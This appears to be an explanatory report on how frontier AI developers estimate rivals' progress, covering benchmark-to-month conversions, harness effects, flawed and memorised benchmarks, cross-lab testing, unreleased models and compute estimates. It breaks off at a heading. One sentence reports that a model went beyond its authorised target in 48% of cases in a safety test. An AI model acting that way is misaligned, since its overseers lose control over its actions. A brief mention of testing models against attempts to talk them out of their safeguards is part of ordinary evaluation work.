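# How AI developers estimate their rivals' progress, and how often they get it wrong

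## What does it mean to judge a rival's progress?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each decides how quickly to build its next model, how long to test it for dangerous behaviour and when to put it on sale, based partly on what it believes its competitors can do. The evidence for that belief is thin, because a company can buy and test a competitor's products but can't see its unfinished models, private research results or plans. Executives and researchers therefore estimate a rival's progress, usually as a length of time, such as three months behind or half a year ahead.

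This report covers frontier developers, or labs, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November to top the Intelligence Index, a ranking both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index, then placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and on 18 November it reported a small gain for Google with Gemini 4 Neon. Meta, xAI and Thinking Machines in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China, also train competing large models.

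### Four things to estimate

A developer may want to know what a rival's released model can do, what its internal models can do, how fast it is improving, and what it intends. People often fail to distinguish between these when they say a company is "ahead".

The released model is the easiest to judge, because outsiders can use it and test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Companies publish benchmark comparisons with rivals' models to sell their products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, claims a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. Benchmarks have flaws, and which model leads can depend on which benchmark is used. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* listed Fable 5.2 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark,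 by 69.9% to 61.2%, but slightly behind it on a benchmark of business workflows, by 51.4% to 53.9%.

An internal model is one that a developer has trained, and may be using, but has not released, so outsiders cannot test it. Other models are released only to some users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, only to organisations that apply for it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that independent evaluators could not test the earlier Mythos 5 at all. Safeguards can also affect outside measurements of capability. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, the safeguards passed roughly 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

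To judge how fast a rival is improving, a developer needs at least two measurements, and the pace can change after the second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 when the best model scored almost 145. Epoch's table lists no better Meta model until Muse Spark, which was released in April 2026 and scored 152.6. Meta gained 19.5 points in a year when the best score overall rose by about 14. An observer in 2025 could have correctly put Meta's released models far behind and still been wrong to assume that Meta would keep falling back.

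A rival's intentions include when it will release a model, to whom, and whether it is trying to build the most capable model. PYMNTS reported that in November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, a very cheap model for repetitive work directed by a larger model, while OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. A benchmark score for Muse Ember would give little idea of how capable a model Meta can build. Companies also change their plans in response to competitors, so a correct estimate can go out of date within days, sometimes because the company that made the estimate acted on it.

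A rival's products can be further behind than its research. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 in Epoch AI's table. The best Anthropic model in the table at that date, Claude Opus 4.7, was a week old and scores 155.9. Someone at OpenAI who thought Anthropic's products were well behind would have been correct, but they would have been wrong to assume that its researchers were equally far behind. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.5, 47 days later, and it very probably had some version of that model running in April.

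### Overestimates, underestimates and how to check them

A developer overestimates a rival if later evidence shows the rival was less advanced than the developer said, and underestimates it if the rival was more advanced. Each estimate has to be judged against a particular set of models at a particular date, so "Anthropic is nearly five months behind", said in April 2026, could be a fair estimate of Anthropic's released models and an underestimate of its internal ones. The claim also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, which is hard to do with a claim like "Google is catching up".

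A developer can overestimate how much a rival's model will affect its own metrics without overestimating the model itself, and the two errors are easy to confuse. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI declared an internal "code red", paused projects outside its core business and hurried out GPT-5.2. On the day GPT-5.2 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Gemini 3 had affected the company's internal metrics "less than feared", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. Concern about the model itself had a basis, since Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best released model on the day it came out, on Epoch AI's current scores. Altman also had an obvious reason to play down a competitor while launching a product against it.

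Later evidence comes in three forms. The most common is a release, when the rival puts a model on sale and everyone can test it. A release is good evidence of the level the rival reached, but it gives only the latest possible date for reaching it, because the model may already have existed for weeks or for most of a year.

Documents can supply the missing date. A court may order a company to disclose emails and internal test results, or an employee may leak them. People wrote these documents for their colleagues before they knew how events would turn out, which makes them better evidence than anything a company publishes about itself. But they are incomplete, because a lawyer or a leaker selected them. Google could learn from the "code red" reports, which came from insiders, that OpenAI felt under pressure, but it would have learned little about the models OpenAI had in training.

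The third form is an admission by the rival that it was ahead or behind at the time. An admission deserves the most weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. A company loses some standing with customers and investors by admitting it had fallen behind, whereas claiming to have been ahead all along is advertising. Admissions and documents are also the main way to check an estimate of intentions, because a release seldom shows what else a company had planned to do instead.

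### From index points to months

The lag between two developers is the time between one reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it. Observers can measure the lag directly only after the second developer has reached that level. Before then, they estimate it by converting a difference in scores into time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a common basis for the conversion. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score on that benchmark. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and in the steepness of their curves, and a single statistical fit across all the data produces the models' index values. Epoch gives a model an index value only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A value of 150 therefore means nothing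 on its own, but a 10-point gain should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

The other ingredient is the pace of the frontier, meaning the best score at each date. Epoch AI found that this score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Fifteen points a year is 1.25 points a month, which gives the formula:

lag in months = (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ 1.25

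In September 2026 Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 165. At 1.25 points a month, that 2-point difference put Anthropic 1.6 months behind. Epoch's more recent trend, fitted to data of 1 September 2026, rises 14 points a year and gives a similar gap of about 1.7 months, reaching 165 in late August and 167 in mid-October. Yet Anthropic released its model two days before OpenAI released Astra.

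The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 1.6 months expresses a 2-point score difference as the time the frontier as a whole would need to gain 2 points at its recent pace. Nobody has observed Anthropic taking 1.6 months to reach Astra's level, and the figure is a forecast of that time only if Anthropic improves at the frontier's average pace and releases its models as soon as they are ready.

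Past cases give some idea of how well that assumption holds. Each row of the table starts with a model that set a new best score and compares the converted gap with the time a rival actually took to release something better. The scores and dates come from Epoch's September table.

| New best model | Rival's best released model that day | Gap in points | Converted lag | Time until the rival released a better one |
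|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.3 | 4.2 months | 7.3 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | 2.2 months | 0.8 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 months | 1.5 months |

The converted lag is almost exact for Google after GPT-5, much too long in the two later cases, and too short for Anthropic after o3. Four cases cannot establish an average error, but they show that a converted lag is a weak forecast of when a rival will catch up. The observed lag is also sensitive to small differences in score. Anthropic came within 0.13 points of o3 in September 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passed it only in November with Claude Opus 4.5. Counting the near miss as a match reduces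 the lag from 7.3 months to 5.5.

A tenth of a point is far too small a difference for the index to measure reliably. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, roughly 3 points either way, and at 1.25 points a month, 3 points equal 2.4 months of progress. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2, which converts to a lag of one month for Anthropic, but the interval for Opus 4.6 lies almost wholly inside the one for GPT-5.3 Codex. Overlapping intervals mean that a lag of a month or two, calculated from scores alone, is too small to support firm conclusions, though the overlap doesn't prove that two models are equal.

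A model's score can also change without anyone retesting it, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 in Epoch's earlier table to 153.1 in the September one, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Epoch scores of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both. By September, Fable 5 led with 162.5, followed by Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. An analyst comparing the same models would have put Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI in July and slightly ahead in September.

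Two indexes can give different lags on the same day. Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equal in September 2026, which implies a lag of zero rather than Epoch AI's 1.6 months. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so these developers may be further behind than their scores suggest.

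How much capability a one-month lead represents also depends on the pace of the field. At the 8 points a year that Epoch measured before April 2024, the 2 points between Astra and Fable 5.1 would have counted as three months, though the difference in capability would have been the same. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. If that relation still holds, a 2-point lead means the higher-scoring model can complete tasks about a third longer.

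Large gaps are safer to convert to months than small ones, since a margin of 3 points matters less when the difference is 12. They can still mislead when the follower rarely releases models. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model in Epoch's table was the year-old Llama 4 Maverick, 25.5 points below the frontier, and the formula put Meta about 20 months behind. When Meta released Muse Spark the next day, the calculated lag fell to just under 5 months. Meta's engineers had been working on the new model while the calculated lag grew, so a rival relying on that figure would have been most wrong the day before the release.

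## What do released models and test scores show, and what do they miss?

A developer can judge a rival's released model by reading what the rival has published, running its own private tests on the model and looking at what outside evaluators found. This is better than subtracting one index score from another. But all of this evidence concerns the released model, and errors in this evidence are often larger than the gaps between the leading companies.

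### How a developer reads a release

Competitors' first evidence about a new model is the launch announcement, in which the developer chooses which scores to report. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity benchmark). A competitor could learn from those figures where OpenAI thought Astra was strongest, but would learn much less about its weaknesses.

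Most large developers also publish a system card, a report on a model's safety testing. It may be more useful to a competitor than the scores, because it describes failures and how the company looked for them. Companies are also more willing to discuss an old model's failures once they have a better one to sell. When OpenAI launched Astra, it disclosed that in a new safety test without production safeguards, its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra never did.

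A developer can pay for access to a rival's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model and collect its answers. The developer can then give its own model and the rival's the same private tests, which the rival can't have trained its model on because it has never seen them.

Independent evaluators also check the scores that developers report. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, validated its set-up for a coding benchmark by running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's own coding agent and reproducing the figures OpenAI had reported, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The match makes it unlikely that OpenAI miscalculated its score, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right thing. CAIS also had to use OpenAI's agent to get the match.

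### Labs testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models by agreement, but OpenAI has also tested Anthropic's models in a way that Anthropic objected to. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to The Decoder, which drew on a report in WIRED, OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to internal tools and systematically compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of GPT-5's launch.

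Anthropic's commercial terms forbid reverse engineering and using the service to "build a competing product" (quoted from WIRED in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*). *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI replied that it had used its access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements. Anthropic promised to keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but the permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate in practice. If a test shows that Claude writes better database code than an unfinished GPT model, OpenAI has measured a competitor, and its engineers also know what to fix before launch.

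OpenAI kept testing Claude. In February 2026, it published an experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, three months after the cut-off.

The fullest record of one lab testing another's models comes from a joint exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. In June and early July, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models, and OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests mostly concerned behaviour, such as flattery or cooperation with misuse, but they give a good idea of what a competitor can learn with generous access.

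Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models for the other, so the testers could do more than ordinary customers, but they still could not test everything. Anthropic's researchers left out o3-pro because it did not work with their tools, and they could not use any test that depended on reading a model's private reasoning. They also ran the Claude models without extended thinking, a mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering, and compared them with o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models. OpenAI mostly left Claude's reasoning switched on.

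A lab designs its tests around its own models, which can distort comparisons. In one test, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that people had previously found to make particular models disobey their instructions. Both Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI expected because the prompts targeted weaknesses in its own models. Bowman and colleagues warned that their average scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts, so the absolute values had no meaning. Automatic grading added more error. In one scenario, where OpenAI tried to talk the models out of their safeguards, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its grader's mistakes.

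Both companies said they were not attempting precise comparisons, but some differences were large enough to be informative. Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and invented more. OpenAI could fairly conclude that Claude was more cautious when unsure, but neither company could infer from these tests how capable the other's next model would be. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, about a month after Anthropic finished testing o3 and before either company had published its results.

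### One model, two scores

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that surrounds the model during a test and controls what it can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, provides an extreme case. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores well if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

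OpenAI had identified the reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it got too long (compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

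ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the developer designed for its model. The table shows the cost of each run, to the nearest $100, and Astra's scores on games that ARC Prize keeps off the public list. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

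| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

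Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness. The Standard harness results are also erratic, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

A rival that wants to compare Astra with its own model should use 62.7%, because ARC Prize gives every company the same Standard harness. If it wants to know what customers will be able to do with Astra, 99.9% is closer, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its products. Mixing the two is a serious mistake. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by the technology news site TNW, found that the comparison that spread after the launch set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it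 had published the same comparison. With the Standard harness used for both models, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

That is still a very large improvement, so a better harness explains only part of the change. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. A competitor who concluded from those scores that OpenAI's models were years from mastering the games would have been wrong within months.

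OpenAI looked into the harness because Sol's score seemed too low. A company has less reason to look for an error that inflates its model's score, so the corrections that companies publish will tend to raise their own scores. In this case, ARC Prize's later runs support OpenAI's explanation, although ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

A competitor can learn more from a record of what a model did than from its score. ARC Prize analyzed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and released its analysis package. Its replays of Astra show the model inventing a compact notation for each game, with short codes for object positions and the order of planned moves. In a separate set-up that let Astra run code, it wrote programs including a maze solver and a tool for predicting where moving guards would go. An engineer at a rival lab could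 use these records to see how Astra succeeded and check whether their own model attempts anything similar.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

Some benchmarks mark correct answers as wrong, and some have answers that were in models' training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI assembled in 2024, had both problems. Its 500 tasks are based on real bugs in open-source software, and a model completes a task if its fix passes hidden tests. Developers came to routinely report scores on it when they launched models.

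OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair failed if it used a different name.

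Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. A lead of a point or two among the top models could therefore come from the faulty tasks alone.

A higher score could also come from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed knowledge of the software's release notes, which revealed a requirement missing from the instructions. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record's rise over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

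OpenAI then tested whether its competitors' models had also memorized answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's ID number. The experiment is also direct evidence that OpenAI examines its rivals' models in detail. It did not measure how many points each model gained from memorization, so nobody can correct the scores to produce a fair ranking.

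OpenAI had a motive for retiring the benchmark, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored the 80.9%. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also withdrew the company's earlier advice that other developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. By then, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

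An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. AI agents working under a researcher's supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). Overly strict tests lower scores by failing correct repairs, while weak tests raise them by passing incomplete ones. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 tasks. Even if only 200 tasks are broken, just 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

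Private benchmarks reduce the problem of leaked answers, and using them can greatly change the estimated lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public data and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, close to the public figure. The difference between public and private results could come from training on leaked answers or from differences in the skills the two groups of benchmarks test. Either way, a lab that looks only at public scores could underestimate its lead over these competitors by half.

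METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, is also weak for strong models, because their estimates depend on long tasks and the test has few of them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks, of which 66 take a person 30 seconds or less and only seven come from a set designed to take at least eight hours. The other 97 come from HCAST, a collection in which about 34% of tasks have public solutions. METR has since added tasks, but in June 2026 it still produced three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. A rival had no good way to choose which one to compare with its own model's.

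### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also improve its ranking by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by showing visitors answers from two unnamed models and asking which they prefer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

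Any ranking based on votes contains random error, and the best of many results has probably benefited from luck. If all 27 variants were equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors, the top one would appear about two standard errors better than it really was. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but this effect appears whenever a company picks the best of several noisy results, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

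Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it did not release. This version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, took second place on LMArena in April 2025. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had labelled the tuned version experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Anyone who relied on the first ranking would have put Meta just behind Google. The released Maverick was more than nine months behind the best model on Epoch AI's scores.

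Rivals could easily download Maverick and test it themselves, but they can't do the same when a company announces results for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### The model outsiders can't test

The economists Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), treat the gap between released and internal models as a basic feature of competition between AI companies. To support this, they cite METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. They conclude that a longer delay before release makes it harder for rivals to agree on restraint. Outsiders usually learn about a particular gap only when the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

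On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Less than three weeks later it released GPT-5, which was a different model. A competitor could have measured GPT-5's abilities perfectly in August and still underestimated OpenAI's progress in mathematics.

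Google DeepMind had a similar gap. A version of its Gemini Deep Think system reached the same gold-medal score that month, but the faster version Google gave its subscribers on 1 August reached only the bronze-medal standard on the same problems in Google's own tests. Developers often make a model smaller and cheaper before release, then train it further to follow instructions well. An internal model can therefore be better at hard problems than anything on sale, but slow or awkward to use. A rival that expects the next product to match the best internal result may overestimate that product.

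In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. For a rival, these proofs are better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because neither a careless grader nor a leaked answer key can make a false proof pass the check. But OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish, and it benefits from the selection. A rival can't tell from the manuscripts alone how many attempts failed or how much computing each success took, and it would need both figures to judge how reliable the model is. Skill in mathematics is also weak evidence of how well the same model writes software or does office work.

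Competitors learned of another internal model because OpenAI decided against releasing it. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, after internal safety tests, the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. GPT-6 Astra had reached its first customers earlier in September. A rival that bought access to GPT-6 Astra on launch day and spent the rest of the month testing it was probably not testing OpenAI's best model, and could not have learned this from the tests.

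It's unclear whether the delay between internal use and release is growing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced results for o3 in December 2024 and released a version four months later. These intervals can't establish a trend because the first starts at the end of training and the second at an announcement. Companies also rarely publish when their staff began using a model.

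There is better evidence that safety has become a more common reason for holding a model back. Anthropic limits access to Mythos 5.2, OpenAI limits access to GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. If this continues, developers will be able to test a smaller share of their rivals' strongest models, even if the average delay stays the same.

A developer knows its own delay exactly and could assume that a competitor's is similar, which is probably better than assuming no delay. But the assumption fails when one company is under more pressure than the other, as OpenAI was when it hurried out GPT-5.2. Third-party evaluators working inside the companies could replace some of this guesswork with observation.

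### Claims that run ahead of the model

A company can gain by appearing further ahead than it is. Customers may wait for its next model instead of signing with a competitor, and investors may pay more for its shares. Exaggeration aimed at customers can also mislead competitors, who read the same announcements.

Even a true announcement can have this effect. When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. ARC Prize tested the preview on its first ARC-AGI benchmark, where it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI measured that version at about 10% on FrontierMath, and ARC Prize measured it at 41% on its benchmark at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

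OpenAI's earlier results were real, and ARC Prize had run its own test. Epoch AI thought that more computing power or a different selection of problems might explain some of the difference on FrontierMath. A competitor that planned for a product as good as the preview would have overestimated what OpenAI would sell in April, but it would have been right that OpenAI knew how to get such results if it spent enough.

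Other claims are mistaken. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

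Outsiders exposed that error quickly because the papers were public and Weil had named a specific achievement. If an executive says only that the company's next model is far ahead of anything on the market, rivals can't check the claim until the release. They also can't correct for exaggeration by assuming every claim is overstated by the same amount, because a company that is worried about regulation, or wants to avoid provoking competitors into speeding up, has a reason to understate its internal models' abilities.

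## What can be inferred from chips, data centres and spending?

Competitors can observe the data centre where a company trains a model before the model is released. The largest AI data centres use as much power as a small city, and outsiders can find their cooling equipment, generators and permits. A competitor can use these to estimate how much power a site can use, then how many chips it holds, then how much training compute those chips could supply. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The last step is to guess how capable a model trained with that much compute would be. Each step adds error, and the guess about capability adds the most.

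### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts do the first steps. In satellite images they look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are especially useful because the chips turn electricity into heat, which the site has to remove. The analysts count and measure the fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use this to estimate how much power the computing equipment uses. They check the result against company statements and permits, such as the air-quality permits that diesel generators need.

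At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Figures from six sources on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Epoch AI now expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

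The method doesn't work for every data centre. Amazon's standard ones have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses. Epoch's database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

Epoch estimates the number of chips in a data centre by dividing the power of the computing equipment by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. By Epoch's figures, an Nvidia H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts in total, so 145 MW could run 100,000 of them. If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4, the true number could be as low as 71,000 or as high as 140,000. The analyst also needs to know which chips the data centre contains. Epoch usually infers this from its records of which chips each company owns, and assumes that a chip starts work about three months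 after its sale.

An analyst who counts a data centre's chips perfectly may still credit them to the wrong company. Reece (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was using Colossus II, a data centre that xAI built in the Memphis area. Companies often keep these arrangements secret, including how much of a site each tenant uses.

### From chips to training compute

The next step is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

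Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. As an illustration, using round numbers rather than any company's real ones, take 100,000 H100-class chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they give:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

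The table shows what happens when one or two of the assumptions change.

| Illustrative case | Chips in the run | Days | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 100,000 | 90 | 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| A third of the chips | 33,333 | 90 | 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |
| A shorter run | 100,000 | 30 | 35% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |
| A third of the chips and a shorter run | 33,333 | 30 | 35% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
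| Low utilisation | 100,000 | 90 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| High utilisation | 100,000 | 90 | 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

The largest of the six results is 13 times the smallest, but the building would look the same from above in every case. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for two Chinese companies, and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The result also depends on the number format, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the illustration. Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit.

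GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how wide the range is for a real model. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With the speed and utilisation from the illustration, the two extremes give 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the upper figure might be too low if OpenAI also used other sites. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company trained the model across several clusters because no single one had enough compute.

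Epoch labels its training-compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". It expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate 90% of the time, within a factor of 10 for a likely one and within a factor of 31 for a speculative one. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. A developer could have better information than Epoch, for instance from a shared supplier, but it would still have to estimate how a rival divides up its chips.

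Some estimates of training compute can't help a rival judge how capable a model is, because they were derived from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch had too little evidence about the hardware used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's scores. Epoch warns researchers to leave such estimates out when they study how compute affects benchmark performance.

### What spending can add

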